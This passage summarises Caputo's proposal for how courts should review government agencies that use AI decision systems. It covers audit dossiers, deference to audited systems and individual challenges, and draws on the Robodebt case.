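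Caputo proposes changing how courts review government agencies that use AI. An agency would keep a dossier on each system it used for a decision, recording the system's purpose, test results, monitoring and versions. If an update changed the system so much that it effectively amended the rule being applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process first. This could give opponents notice before the change affected anyone. Judges would defer to the agency if it had properly audited the system for accuracy and fairness.

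One audit can cover many decisions, so Caputo expects the cost of oversight to grow more slowly than the number of decisions. In the Robodebt case, an audit comparing averaged income with the payslips of a few hundred people would probably have exposed the error before Centrelink sent out notices in bulk. But the department kept averaging incomes despite the warnings it already had, so an audit would have helped only if someone outside the department could see the result and had the power to stop the notices.

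Deference could also protect an error that the auditors had not thought to look for. A court could limit this risk by deferring only on the points an audit had tested and by letting people challenge errors in their own cases. These challenges would bring back some of the caseload that audits are meant to reduce, but without them, someone with an unusual case could wrongly lose a benefit because the court deferred to a system that was accurate for most other people.
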